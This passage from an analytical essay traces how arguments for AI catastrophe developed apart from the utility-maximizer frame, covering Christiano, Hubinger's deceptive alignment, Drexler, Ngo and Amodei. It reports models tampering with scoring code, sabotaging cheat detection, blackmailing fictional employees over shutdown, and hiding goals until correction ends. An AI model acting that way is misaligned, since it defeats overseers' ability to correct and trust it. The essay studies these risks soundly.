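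The evidence on RLHF favours the critics, but less than they first claimed. OpenAI found that its labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained on examples. But RLHF had trained the smaller model to please labellers, and Ngo conceded in the comments that allowing for this could shrink its advantage a lot. Critics also cite Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in 2023, as an example of what chatbots are like without RLHF. Sydney was often hostile to users, but Habryka's version of this argument relied on Gwern Branwen's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

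In the comments on *What just happened?*, Marks argued that progress on alignment will always make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. Showing that safety work sped up AI therefore doesn't settle whether that work did more harm than good. He also thought Ngo had ignored what went well, such as that current systems could cause a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that many of them reason in ordinary language that people can read. Ngo granted that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck.

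A commenter reported that Yudkowsky had approved of OpenAI's early RLHF research. Another clarified that Yudkowsky had praised a later paper on summarizing, because its authors had realized that their method would break down if pushed too far and had measured how far it could go. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

Ngo also retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper, which alerted other researchers to how capable language models might become. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was the paper's senior author, though he suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei.

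Christiano thinks the stronger charge against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models at all. Commenters' estimates of the effect vary widely. One, who thinks the harm is overstated, put the upper limit for the whole AI safety community at two to four years. That figure covers far more people and projects than Christiano's estimate of a few days, and all these estimates are informed guesses at best.

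## Arguments for catastrophe that did not assume a utility maximizer

The classic four-step argument for catastrophe starts with an agent that pursues a fixed goal. Nobody writes a goal into a neural network, so people who expected AGI to come from networks had reason to look for arguments with a different starting point. Several researchers published such arguments between 2015 and 2019. Some moved further from the utility-maximizer frame than others, and three grades of dependence help to compare them:

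- **A coherent agent:** the argument fails unless the AI acts consistently on one fixed utility function.
- **A training objective:** the argument requires only that developers train or select systems by a score. The finished system need not have goals of its own.
- **No single agent:** the harm can come from many AI systems, companies and people together, even if none of them is aiming at it.

An argument can depend on training objectives without assuming a single agent, because an economy full of trained systems could go wrong with nobody in charge. Other arguments assume more than a training objective but less than a coherent agent. They require an AI that has learned a goal, but it may pursue that goal as inconsistently as people pursue theirs.

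### Global risks and practical accidents

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, argued that AI deserved as much engineering care as a bridge and that his field fell short of even that standard. He cited a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset but 58% on a similar-looking one.

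He then asked whether advanced AI called for extra precautions. He counted only dangers that could seriously affect a large share of the world's population, and listed five:

- **Cyberattacks:** a small group could take over internet-connected devices such as cars and use them as weapons.
- **Autonomous weapons:** terrorists or governments could use cheap drones that are hard to detect or stop.
- **Mis-optimization:** a powerful AI could pursue too narrow a goal and harm people along the way.
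- **Unemployment:** jobs could disappear faster than governments could respond, making whole societies unstable.
- **Opaque systems:** people could lose the ability to understand or intervene in the systems that run governments and economies.

Steinhardt thought each danger was unlikely but worried that their combined probability could be large. To illustrate with invented figures, if five independent dangers each have a 3% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

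Only mis-optimization resembles the classic argument about a utility maximizer. Unemployment and opaque systems could cause harm without any single agent. People supply the bad intentions in cyberattacks and most uses of autonomous weapons, so these cases are no evidence either way about whether an AI would turn against its makers.

Steinhardt took mis-optimization seriously because he thought AI could learn facts more easily than values. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can detect them, but it may never get evidence that its values are wrong. He still described an AI's goal as a utility function, usually one that programmers had coded by hand, but his point applies equally to a goal that a network learns in training.

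The next year Steinhardt and Christiano joined a project with a narrower scope. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt only with accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from flaws in a system's design or training. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to work.
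- **Reward hacking:** it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn to throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, although nobody has time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned on factory floors to use harsh cleaning products that would damage an office.

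Nobody can list in advance everything a robot shouldn't damage, so a designer might penalize it for any change to its surroundings. But the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with the results of doing nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is also dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. One measure of an agent's influence counts how many different outcomes it can choose between. By that measure, an agent that can cut power to a million homes has very little influence if its only choice is whether the power is on or off.

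Most of these accidents require only a training objective. Distributional shift can affect even a system that seeks no goal, such as a speech recognizer that fails on an unfamiliar accent. The exception is an extreme form of reward hacking, in which an agent tampers with whatever computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues observed that if a person helps give the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This argument assumes that the AI plans how to get reward, but training with rewards does not guarantee that it will.

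"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking "extreme scenarios". Its conclusion called small accidents a very concrete threat, partly because they could make the public lose trust in AI, and said the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge. The paper did not explain how an accident could grow into an irreversible disaster.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have focused on accidents as much because of its readers as because of its authors' beliefs, since Amodei and Christiano, who co-wrote it, both feared worse. Olah's post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". In an interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016, *Transcript*) recalled that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had often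 insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) told two stories of AI catastrophe to replace the usual picture, which he thought was probably wrong. In that picture, one powerful AI takes its makers by surprise and overwhelms humanity.

His first story depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

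Crime is another of his examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report half of them. The city uses a program to choose between two policies, and the program learns only from the number of reports.

| | Burglaries | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 500 |
| Policy A: better patrols | 900 | 450 |
| Policy B: long forms and unhelpful officers | 1,000 | 300 |

The program picks policy B because it cuts reports by 40%, while policy A cuts them by only 10%. The program does not have to want anything to do this, since a spreadsheet that sorted the policies by number of reports would make the same choice. If the city added a yearly survey of residents, policy B might lose, but a program that can try thousands of policies may find one that also discourages honest answers to the survey. Machine learning makes the problem worse because it can search so many possibilities.

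Christiano expected people to keep repairing their measures for a while. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to manage the repairs by reasoning, and they would hand that job to machines that also learned by trial and error. As in his 2016 essay, companies would turn to manipulation for profit. Investors' fortunes would grow, but their advisers would only make them feel influential. Any country that substantially slowed these changes would fall behind economically and militarily. People would lose their ability to steer society, though there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

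This story depends on training objectives but doesn't require a single agent. For the damage to be permanent, something must also stop people from abandoning a bad statistic, as they usually can. Christiano argued that millions of systems pursuing simple goals would together oppose any large-scale repair. Some of that resistance could come from ordinary competition, since a company will lobby against a reform that threatens its profits.

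In a 2021 interview with Filan, he gave a stronger reason. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want to go back. This version requires AIs to have goals of their own, which is more than a training objective, but it still doesn't require a consistent utility function.

*Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021) makes the good objection that organizations suffer when they chase the wrong number. A firm that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. This casts doubt on Christiano's story about companies, but it is weaker against his example of law enforcement, because a police force doesn't go out of business when victims stop reporting crimes. Christiano conceded that the early stages would look much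 like corporate lobbying, so his argument depends on AI making a familiar problem far worse.

### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second story is about what training might produce by accident. Training tries out a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for any reason would score well, because good performance is a way to get influence. Developers might not be able to tell it from a system that was only trying to do its job. If they gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best way to gain influence.

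He did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many goals would lead a system to do so, and only a narrow range would match what its developers intended. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to scheme. If influence-seeking systems did become common, they would stay useful and look harmless until the world could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures, and afterwards people would be unable to remove the systems responsible.

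Christiano thought it made no difference whether the reasoning took place in one computer or across an economy, so this argument doesn't require a single agent either. But it does rely on Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that resources and self-preservation are useful for many different goals. It also requires that the systems care about the fairly distant future and keep their goals long enough to wait for an opportunity.

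Three months later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how a network might come to have such a goal. MIRI supported the research. The paper defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

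The procedure that trains a network is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that reduce error. It may produce a network that is also an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer. This network's objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, a program trained in mazes where every door is red could learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody would see the difference until it met a blue door.

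A network with the wrong objective might also hide it, which they called deceptive alignment. In their example, developers want an agent to go to corner A of a small grid, but it has learned to want corner B. The agent runs five times, and the developers can correct it only after the first run or the second. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that understands this will behave well until training ends.

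Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The agent has an objective that extends past the next correction.
2. It knows that training is selecting for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of correction to go away eventually.

They acknowledged in a footnote relying on something close to a coherent agent. They assumed that a network that searches internally will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one. A later forum essay, *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, objects that deceptive alignment in general depends on this assumption. According to the essay, intelligent systems are better described as repeating kinds of thinking that have worked before.

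The agent in the grid doesn't have to be fully coherent, so the objection is weaker than it looks. An employee with muddled preferences can still work hard until the manager leaves. The agent only has to keep wanting B for five runs and understand when the corrections will stop.

### Whether coherence implies goals

Some AI-risk theorists took the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro had used, as a reason to expect any highly capable AI to become a coherent agent. If being coherent also meant pursuing goals in the world, Christiano's systems would eventually become the agents described in the classic argument, however they were trained.

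Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, disputed the last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). His argument was that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches on the floor, and let *h* be a complete history of the world. Define

*U*(*h*) = 1 if the robot makes exactly the twitches in *h* that it would in fact make, and 0 otherwise

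The robot always scores 1, so it maximizes *U* perfectly, yet it has no use for money, computers or power. Similarly, Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles loses nothing if the traveller wants the drive itself. Knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility therefore gives no reason to expect it to be dangerous unless one also knows something about its goals.

The main reply came from Katja Grace of AI Impacts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace accepted that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but argued that it could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. She also argued that inventing a utility function for an AI does not show that the AI is internally coherent.

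In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. The program may want exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to change it.

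Grace expected such changes to make an AI more goal-directed. For example, if an AI values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing twitching. It will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively. She did not know how strong this pressure was, and noted that people had not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubted that the pressure would clearly apply to a system with nothing resembling preferences inside it.

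*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, published on LessWrong, likewise called Shah's argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah is right that the theorem cannot establish danger without further premises. Grace's reply makes those premises more plausible for an AI that already wants things, but not for one that doesn't. Christiano, and Hubinger and colleagues, did not rely on Shah's conclusion or Grace's, because they looked for the source of an AI's goals in its training.

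### Many services and no central agent

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described AI development as the production of services, each of which does a particular kind of task. Developers could add new services without any system having to modify itself. AI could eventually provide the full range of services at a superintelligent level, including the development of new services.

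Drexler recommended building AI as separate services for particular tasks, which he said companies were already doing. A service that translates documents has no use for control over the world, and people can check it against a narrow specification. He thought keeping to this model would make AI easier to align.

Drexler's model does not assume a single agent, but it does not rely on scaling either. People who hold the strong scaling hypothesis expect one large network to acquire many abilities nobody planned, whereas Drexler expected development to stay divided among specialized systems. Later language models fit the strong hypothesis better in this respect, since the same network can translate, write code and give medical advice. Companies have also turned these models into agents because customers want work done without constant supervision.

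Dividing AI into services would not remove Christiano's worries either. A service that manages crime statistics can learn to suppress reports without information about the rest of the economy. Christiano also argued that once influence-seekers exist, a messy, distributed world gives them more opportunities to expand. Separate services would mainly help before influence-seekers emerge, by making it easier for people to understand each part and prevent them from emerging.

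### The argument restated for neural networks

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) combined these ideas into an argument about AGI built by training a large network to predict data and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the argument's first step, the network learns to exploit mistakes in people's feedback. OpenAI had already seen a simple case, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

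A network that also detects that it is in training can use such tricks only when nobody will notice. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on subjects such as its own architecture and training.

In the second step, the network learns goals that its developers did not intend and applies them to new situations. Ngo and colleagues define goals broadly, so that an AI has one if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Its goals may conflict with each other. For instance, an AI that wanted both to be honest and to make money might look for profitable schemes that its own idea of honesty did not rule out. In the third step, the network seeks power to achieve its goals, and behaves well in training so that people will deploy it.

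This argument assumes something between a coherent agent and a training objective, but some of its support still comes from the older utility-maximizer frame. To link goals with power, Ngo and colleagues cited theorems about agents that choose optimally, which other researchers had extended to some agents that choose less than optimally. They also expected very intelligent agents to be very good at achieving their goals, and cited Legg and Hutter, who had defined intelligence as that ability.

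Evidence for the first step has since become strong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored it. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten, so it evidently had not misunderstood what the user wanted.

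*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the second step some support. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in other ways. In 12% of attempts at one task, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The study shows that a training objective can produce bad conduct well beyond the original task, though the researchers had deliberately made the cheating easy to learn.

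It is less clear whether such models are becoming coherent agents. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function more closely. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes on actual tasks, and found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their mistakes varied between attempts rather than consistently serving a wrong goal. A model that fails in this way can still cause a serious accident, but it is a poor match for the patient influence-seeker in Christiano's second story.

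## Whether concern about AI risk was separable from the utility-maximizer frame

Many people find a rogue AI implausible and so dismiss the risk of catastrophe altogether, a step that Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a mistake. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will pursue a fixed goal could dismiss the risk in the same way. The researchers who backed neural networks and were afraid anyway seem to show that this would be a mistake too. In full, the argument from their example is:

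1. Before May 2020, some people both feared catastrophe from advanced AI and backed neural networks.
2. Their fear did not rest on the utility-maximizer frame.
3. If some people's fear did not rest on the frame, concern about AI risk was separable from the frame.
4. So concern about AI risk was separable from the frame.

Such people did exist. Legg, Christiano and Amodei clearly qualify, and Sutskever probably does.

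It is much harder to show that their fear did not depend on the frame. A fear depends on the frame if it would mostly disappear once the person became convinced that advanced AI would not behave like a maximizer. Nobody tested Legg's fear this way in 2008. He might have been just as afraid without the mathematics of reward maximization, or he might never have started to worry.

Christiano's concern is easier to separate from the utility-maximizer frame, because the catastrophes he described in *What failure looks like* don't require a maximizer. That is good evidence of what he could argue by 2019, when he wrote it. But he had begun posting on LessWrong nine years earlier, so it is a poor guide to what first worried him.

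These researchers' support for neural networks doesn't show whether their fears depended on the utility-maximizer frame, because a person's view of how engineers will build an AI doesn't reveal their view of how it will behave. Drawing conclusions about concern in general from a few people's fears is difficult for a different reason, because "separable" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "separable"

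- **Logical:** there is a good argument for catastrophe that does not use the frame.
- **Biographical:** a particular person came to worry without relying on the frame.
- **Historical:** the worry would have spread among researchers and donors even if nobody had developed the frame.

An argument for AI risk can be good without assuming utility maximizers, but that doesn't show how anyone came to worry. A child who learns from a teacher that the earth is round might prove it years later by watching ships sink below the horizon. The proof works without the teacher, but the child might never have thought of watching ships without the lesson. If one person came to worry independently of the maximizer frame, that doesn't show that the argument behind the worry is good, since a frightening film could have the same effect. It is also weak evidence about whether thousands of other people would have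 worried too.

The logical claim is the easiest to establish because one good argument is enough, whoever holds it. Christiano and Steinhardt had both published candidate arguments by 2019. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019), Richard Ngo counted at least six serious arguments and thought a person could believe any one of them without believing the others. Nielsen argues that the main danger comes from the power superintelligence would give people, and from how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. That danger would remain even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

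Being a utility maximizer isn't enough to make an AI dangerous either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in those states. An AI's utility function could likewise give some weight to people.

### The frame and neural networks

People combined the frame with neural networks in all four possible ways:

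| | Backed neural networks or planned for them | Doubted them or did not bet on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the frame** | Legg: defined intelligence with AIXI's mathematics, then co-founded DeepMind | MIRI: studied ideal agents and looked for an alternative to training networks |
| **Relied on it less or rejected it** | Christiano: prepared for AGI built with existing methods | Drexler: expected many specialized services and did not bet on scale |

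Legg's example shows that the utility-maximizer frame did not by itself rule out neural networks, since it describes what a system does, not how it is built. MIRI doubted networks mainly because they are hard to understand, and they are just as hard to understand if they don't maximize anything. A person could therefore reject MIRI's view of networks and keep its view of agents, or the reverse.

The actual positions did not divide as neatly as the table shows. MIRI spent about a year on a research agenda for machine learning. Christiano worried in 2016 about systems trained to maximize profit, and in 2021 he still illustrated misalignment to Filan with an AI that wanted there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run. He differed from the classic picture mainly in how he expected things to go wrong. He compared misaligned AIs to bad employees who outnumber humans ten to one, and people to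 a very rich man whose instructions never seem to lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

Four hand-picked examples also can't show how closely the two opinions went together. If 45 of 50 people who used the frame doubted neural networks, and 45 of 50 who didn't use it backed them, the opinions would be closely linked, but the remaining ten people would still provide examples of the other two combinations. Nobody has counted how many researchers actually held each combination.

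### The arguments that people gave in 2019

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined the case for AI risk shortly before GPT-3. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski treated Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the standard version of that case. Bostrom argued that catastrophe was likely because AI would be hard to align and its abilities would jump suddenly. The jump mattered because it would give one system a decisive lead over all others and leave people no time to learn from mistakes.

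Adamczewski found that newer arguments for concern about AI no longer relied on some earlier assumptions. Christiano and Katja Grace still worried about alignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would gradually erode the things people value.

This is weak evidence of separability, because Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump, not the assumption of a maximizer. An AI could arrive suddenly or gradually whether or not it was a maximizer. The arguments about misuse, war and competition don't require a maximizer, but Adamczewski thought those risks would rarely be large enough to threaten humanity's whole future. He also complained that it was often unclear which argument motivated people. In a reply to *A shift in arguments for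 AI risk*, Rohin Shah said his own main reason was that AI would have a very large effect and it was worth trying to make that effect good.

The other researcher was Ben Garfinkel, who had helped Adamczewski with many of his ideas. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published his criticism as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* in July 2020, but according to Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he had recorded the interview about a year earlier. He had three objections to the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky:

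- **The sudden jump:** they tended to assume that AI would change little until one system abruptly matched a human mind. Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like that below 10%.
- **Goals added at the end:** they described intelligence and goals as separate projects, as if engineers would build a superintelligent machine and then have to choose its goal before a deadline. In machine learning the two develop together. A cleaning robot that earns reward only for removing dust will rip open sofa cushions to find more, and nobody will want to use it until its makers have found a better way to convey what they want.
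- **Counting possible goals:** they argued that most goals would lead a capable AI to do terrible things, so engineers would probably build a terrible AI. But most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. With 100 windows there are about 10^30 combinations of open and closed, and only one has every window closed. Engineers still manage to build that one.

The objection about counting goals is the most damaging to the frame as early writers used it. Those writers could answer that training may produce a goal nobody chose, and that a clever system would hide that goal. Garfinkel found this idea too new and vague to judge. He replied that if progress was gradual, weaker systems would try to deceive people and fail, and everyone would see the problem in time to work on it.

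Garfinkel was right to expect visible failures before a disaster. In laboratory tests that Amodei describes, Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its off switch, and other companies' leading models often did the same. But another Anthropic model detected during some safety tests that it was being tested, so later failures may be harder to see.

Garfinkel's history shows why the meanings of "separable" need to be distinguished. Reading *Superintelligence* first drew him into the field. By 2019 he had serious doubts about its central argument but still thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, so his concern no longer depended on the argument that had started it.

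He was uneasy, though, about what would replace that argument. Before GPT-3, the newer arguments, which did not rely on a maximizer, consisted of a few blog posts. He did not think they were developed enough for him to feel comfortable calling for millions of dollars in funding on their basis alone.

### Where the backers' worries came from

One objection to the argument based on the backers is that several of them may have learned to worry about AI from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The documents partly support this objection.

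**Legg** had close ties to Yudkowsky's institute, which awarded him a $10,000 prize for his research. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) names a co-founder of DeepMind, presumably Legg, among the people Yudkowsky inspired. However, it was Kurzweil's book that led Legg to expect human-level AI, and it is unclear when he began to fear it.

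Sutskever's January 2016 email is almost the only early record of his fear, and it doesn't show that he had thought of the danger independently. He was responding to the scenario in "Should AI Be Open?", a blog post by the well-known LessWrong writer Scott Alexander that a correspondent had sent to Musk.

Christiano had spent six years among LessWrong's writers when he published his essay on prosaic AGI. He later disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points, but he isn't an example of someone who came to the subject of AI risk without encountering the utility-maximizer frame.

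Amodei is the best candidate for a researcher whose concern about AI risk was separable from the utility-maximizer frame. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, he recalls reading Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" when it came out in 2000 and says it had "a profound impact" on him. Joy, a computer scientist, feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause destruction on a scale previously possible only for states. His essay grew out of a meeting with Kurzweil and discusses the book that Legg had read, so Amodei's and Legg's interest goes back partly to a source that had nothing to do with utility functions.

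This is still one man's memory of 25 years earlier, and Amodei quotes Joy on people misusing technology, not on AI acting by itself. By 2016 Amodei certainly knew the classic argument, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited Bostrom's book as an example of the "extreme scenarios" it set aside.

**Hassabis** is a mixed case, and his early fear is poorly documented. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared that crowd's belief that the best chance of safe AI was a single project with the best scientists gathered in one secluded place. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project and the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*.

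A person can learn a worry from someone without accepting that person's reasons for it, so none of this affects the logical claim. But it leaves the biographical claim with one fairly good example, Amodei, and several people whose worries nobody can now trace to a single source.

### Reinforcement learning as reward maximization

Another objection is that researchers who rejected the frame brought it back in with their methods. Legg, Christiano and Amodei all expected to use reinforcement learning, whose textbook definition is a maximization problem. Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to raise

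J(θ) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ]

where each *r* is the reward at one step and E[…] is the average over everything that might happen. This has the same form as expected utility, with total reward in place of utility.

But the formula describes how training changes the network, and the finished network may not maximize anything. Suppose a simple robot earns one point for turning left and none for turning right. Training raises its chance of turning left from 50% to nearly 100%. Its owners then stop training it and start giving the point for turning right instead. AIXI in its place would notice the change and turn right, but the robot will keep turning left because it doesn't use the points when it chooses.

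A network can also learn to predict rewards and plan how to get them, and more capable networks may be more likely to do so. The objection is therefore right that these researchers all relied on some kind of maximization. But they used it to describe training, and only Legg had also built his theory around a finished agent that maximizes.

### Whether the worry would have spread anyway

One objection is that a handful of people may be exceptions. This is a serious problem for the historical claim, which is about a whole community. It doesn't affect the logical claim, which doesn't depend on the number of people, or the biographical claim, which a single clear case would establish.

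The limited evidence suggests that the classic arguments were a major reason people began working on AI safety. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had warned decades earlier that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and Joy's essay reached a large audience in 2000, but a field of research developed only after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked out a detailed argument. Garfinkel told Lempel that their arguments had heavily influenced many of the people who chose to work on AI safety and were still drawing newcomers.

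But neural networks began to succeed in the same years. *Superintelligence* came out two years after a deep network won ImageNet, and people who watched machines improve that fast might have started to worry without reading Bostrom. The book also combined the frame with a sudden jump in ability and much else, so its influence did not come from the frame alone. Garfinkel added that its abstractions and unrealistic examples put off many machine-learning researchers, and that it contained very little about how people actually trained AI. The frame may have slowed the spread of concern among those researchers.

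Ngo made his list after a conference on AGI in January 2019, where he was struck by how much people's reasons for caring about safety varied. He considered several explanations for why the reasons had become more varied, including that readers had misunderstood the early writers and only the emphasis had shifted. A commenter on Adamczewski's work suggested that people with different worries already existed in 2010 but weren't counted as part of the field. If so, some concern had existed without the frame all along, though it had not yet attracted much organized research.

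### Amodei's argument in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains his fear of AI without using the utility-maximizer frame, and does so more fully than any of the other backers of neural networks. He first describes what he takes to be the usual argument, in which an AI trained on many tasks learns to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them.

He objects that this turns "a vague conceptual argument" into a proof. In particular, it assumes that an AI will cleanly pursue one narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found that a model picks up a large range of humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and that later training mostly selects among them instead of giving it a new goal.

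His own, looser argument is that AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be persistent and focused, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, a behaviour that is both could threaten everyone. For example, a model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it should rebel. Another might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game it has to win. A model might also be drawn to power as part of its character, as some people are, rather than as a means to an end.

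Amodei has dropped the fixed goal but kept much of the classic picture. His AI must still be coherent enough to carry out a long plan, and he still imagines it taking over the world. Christiano's bad employees could ruin the future without such a plan. Amodei also gives up the reason to expect disaster that the early writers wanted. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and claims only that the risk is real and hard to remove. Four of the five kinds of risk in his essay don't require an AI with aims of its own. Terrorists could use AI to kill, rulers could use it to seize power, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and it could change the world too fast for societies to cope.

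The essay is good evidence for the logical claim, but it is poor evidence of what Amodei believed before GPT-3. His case against the single goal draws on experiments with models that did not exist then, and as the head of a company that builds such models, he has an interest in denying that disaster is inevitable. He says that more than a decade of working with unpredictable systems made him sceptical of theoretical arguments. If so, his scepticism began around the time he was training speech recognizers at Baidu.

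## How other machine-learning researchers received them

Most machine-learning researchers accepted neural networks after 2012, but they could still disagree with Legg and Amodei by refusing to talk about AGI, seeing no reason to fear it, or doubting that larger networks would lead to it. Andrew Ng, for example, was chief scientist at Baidu when Amodei saw its speech recognizers improve with more layers and data, yet Ng became one of the best-known critics of fears about AI.

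### Talk of AGI

Few researchers used the term AGI in the 2000s. The physicist Mark Gubrud had coined it in 1997, and according to TIME, Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularized it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel. When hiring for DeepMind, Legg looked for people who were comfortable thinking far beyond existing technology. He recalled that when he talked to applicants about AGI and its risks, a lot of them found the subject "completely bonkers". They had applied to a company whose purpose was to build AGI, so researchers elsewhere were probably no more receptive.

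In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. AAAI lists Ng among the panel's members. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They traced such fears mainly to the public, novelists and futurists, although Legg had discussed them in a thesis he finished the year before. They wrote that AI scientists openly found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

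The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But it also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn.

Researchers were more willing to discuss human-level machines when asked for a date. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median answer was a 50% chance of such machines by about 2040 to 2050. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, and he expected people who didn't specialize in AGI to be more cautious. In his own survey they were only slightly more cautious, with a median date of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

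### Why the field ignored the danger

Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was the most prominent academic to take the danger seriously before 2015. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. He explained why in an interview with a charity evaluator, which Jacob Steinhardt also joined. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he gave several reasons:

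- People associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe of the field that usually lacked strong technical credentials.
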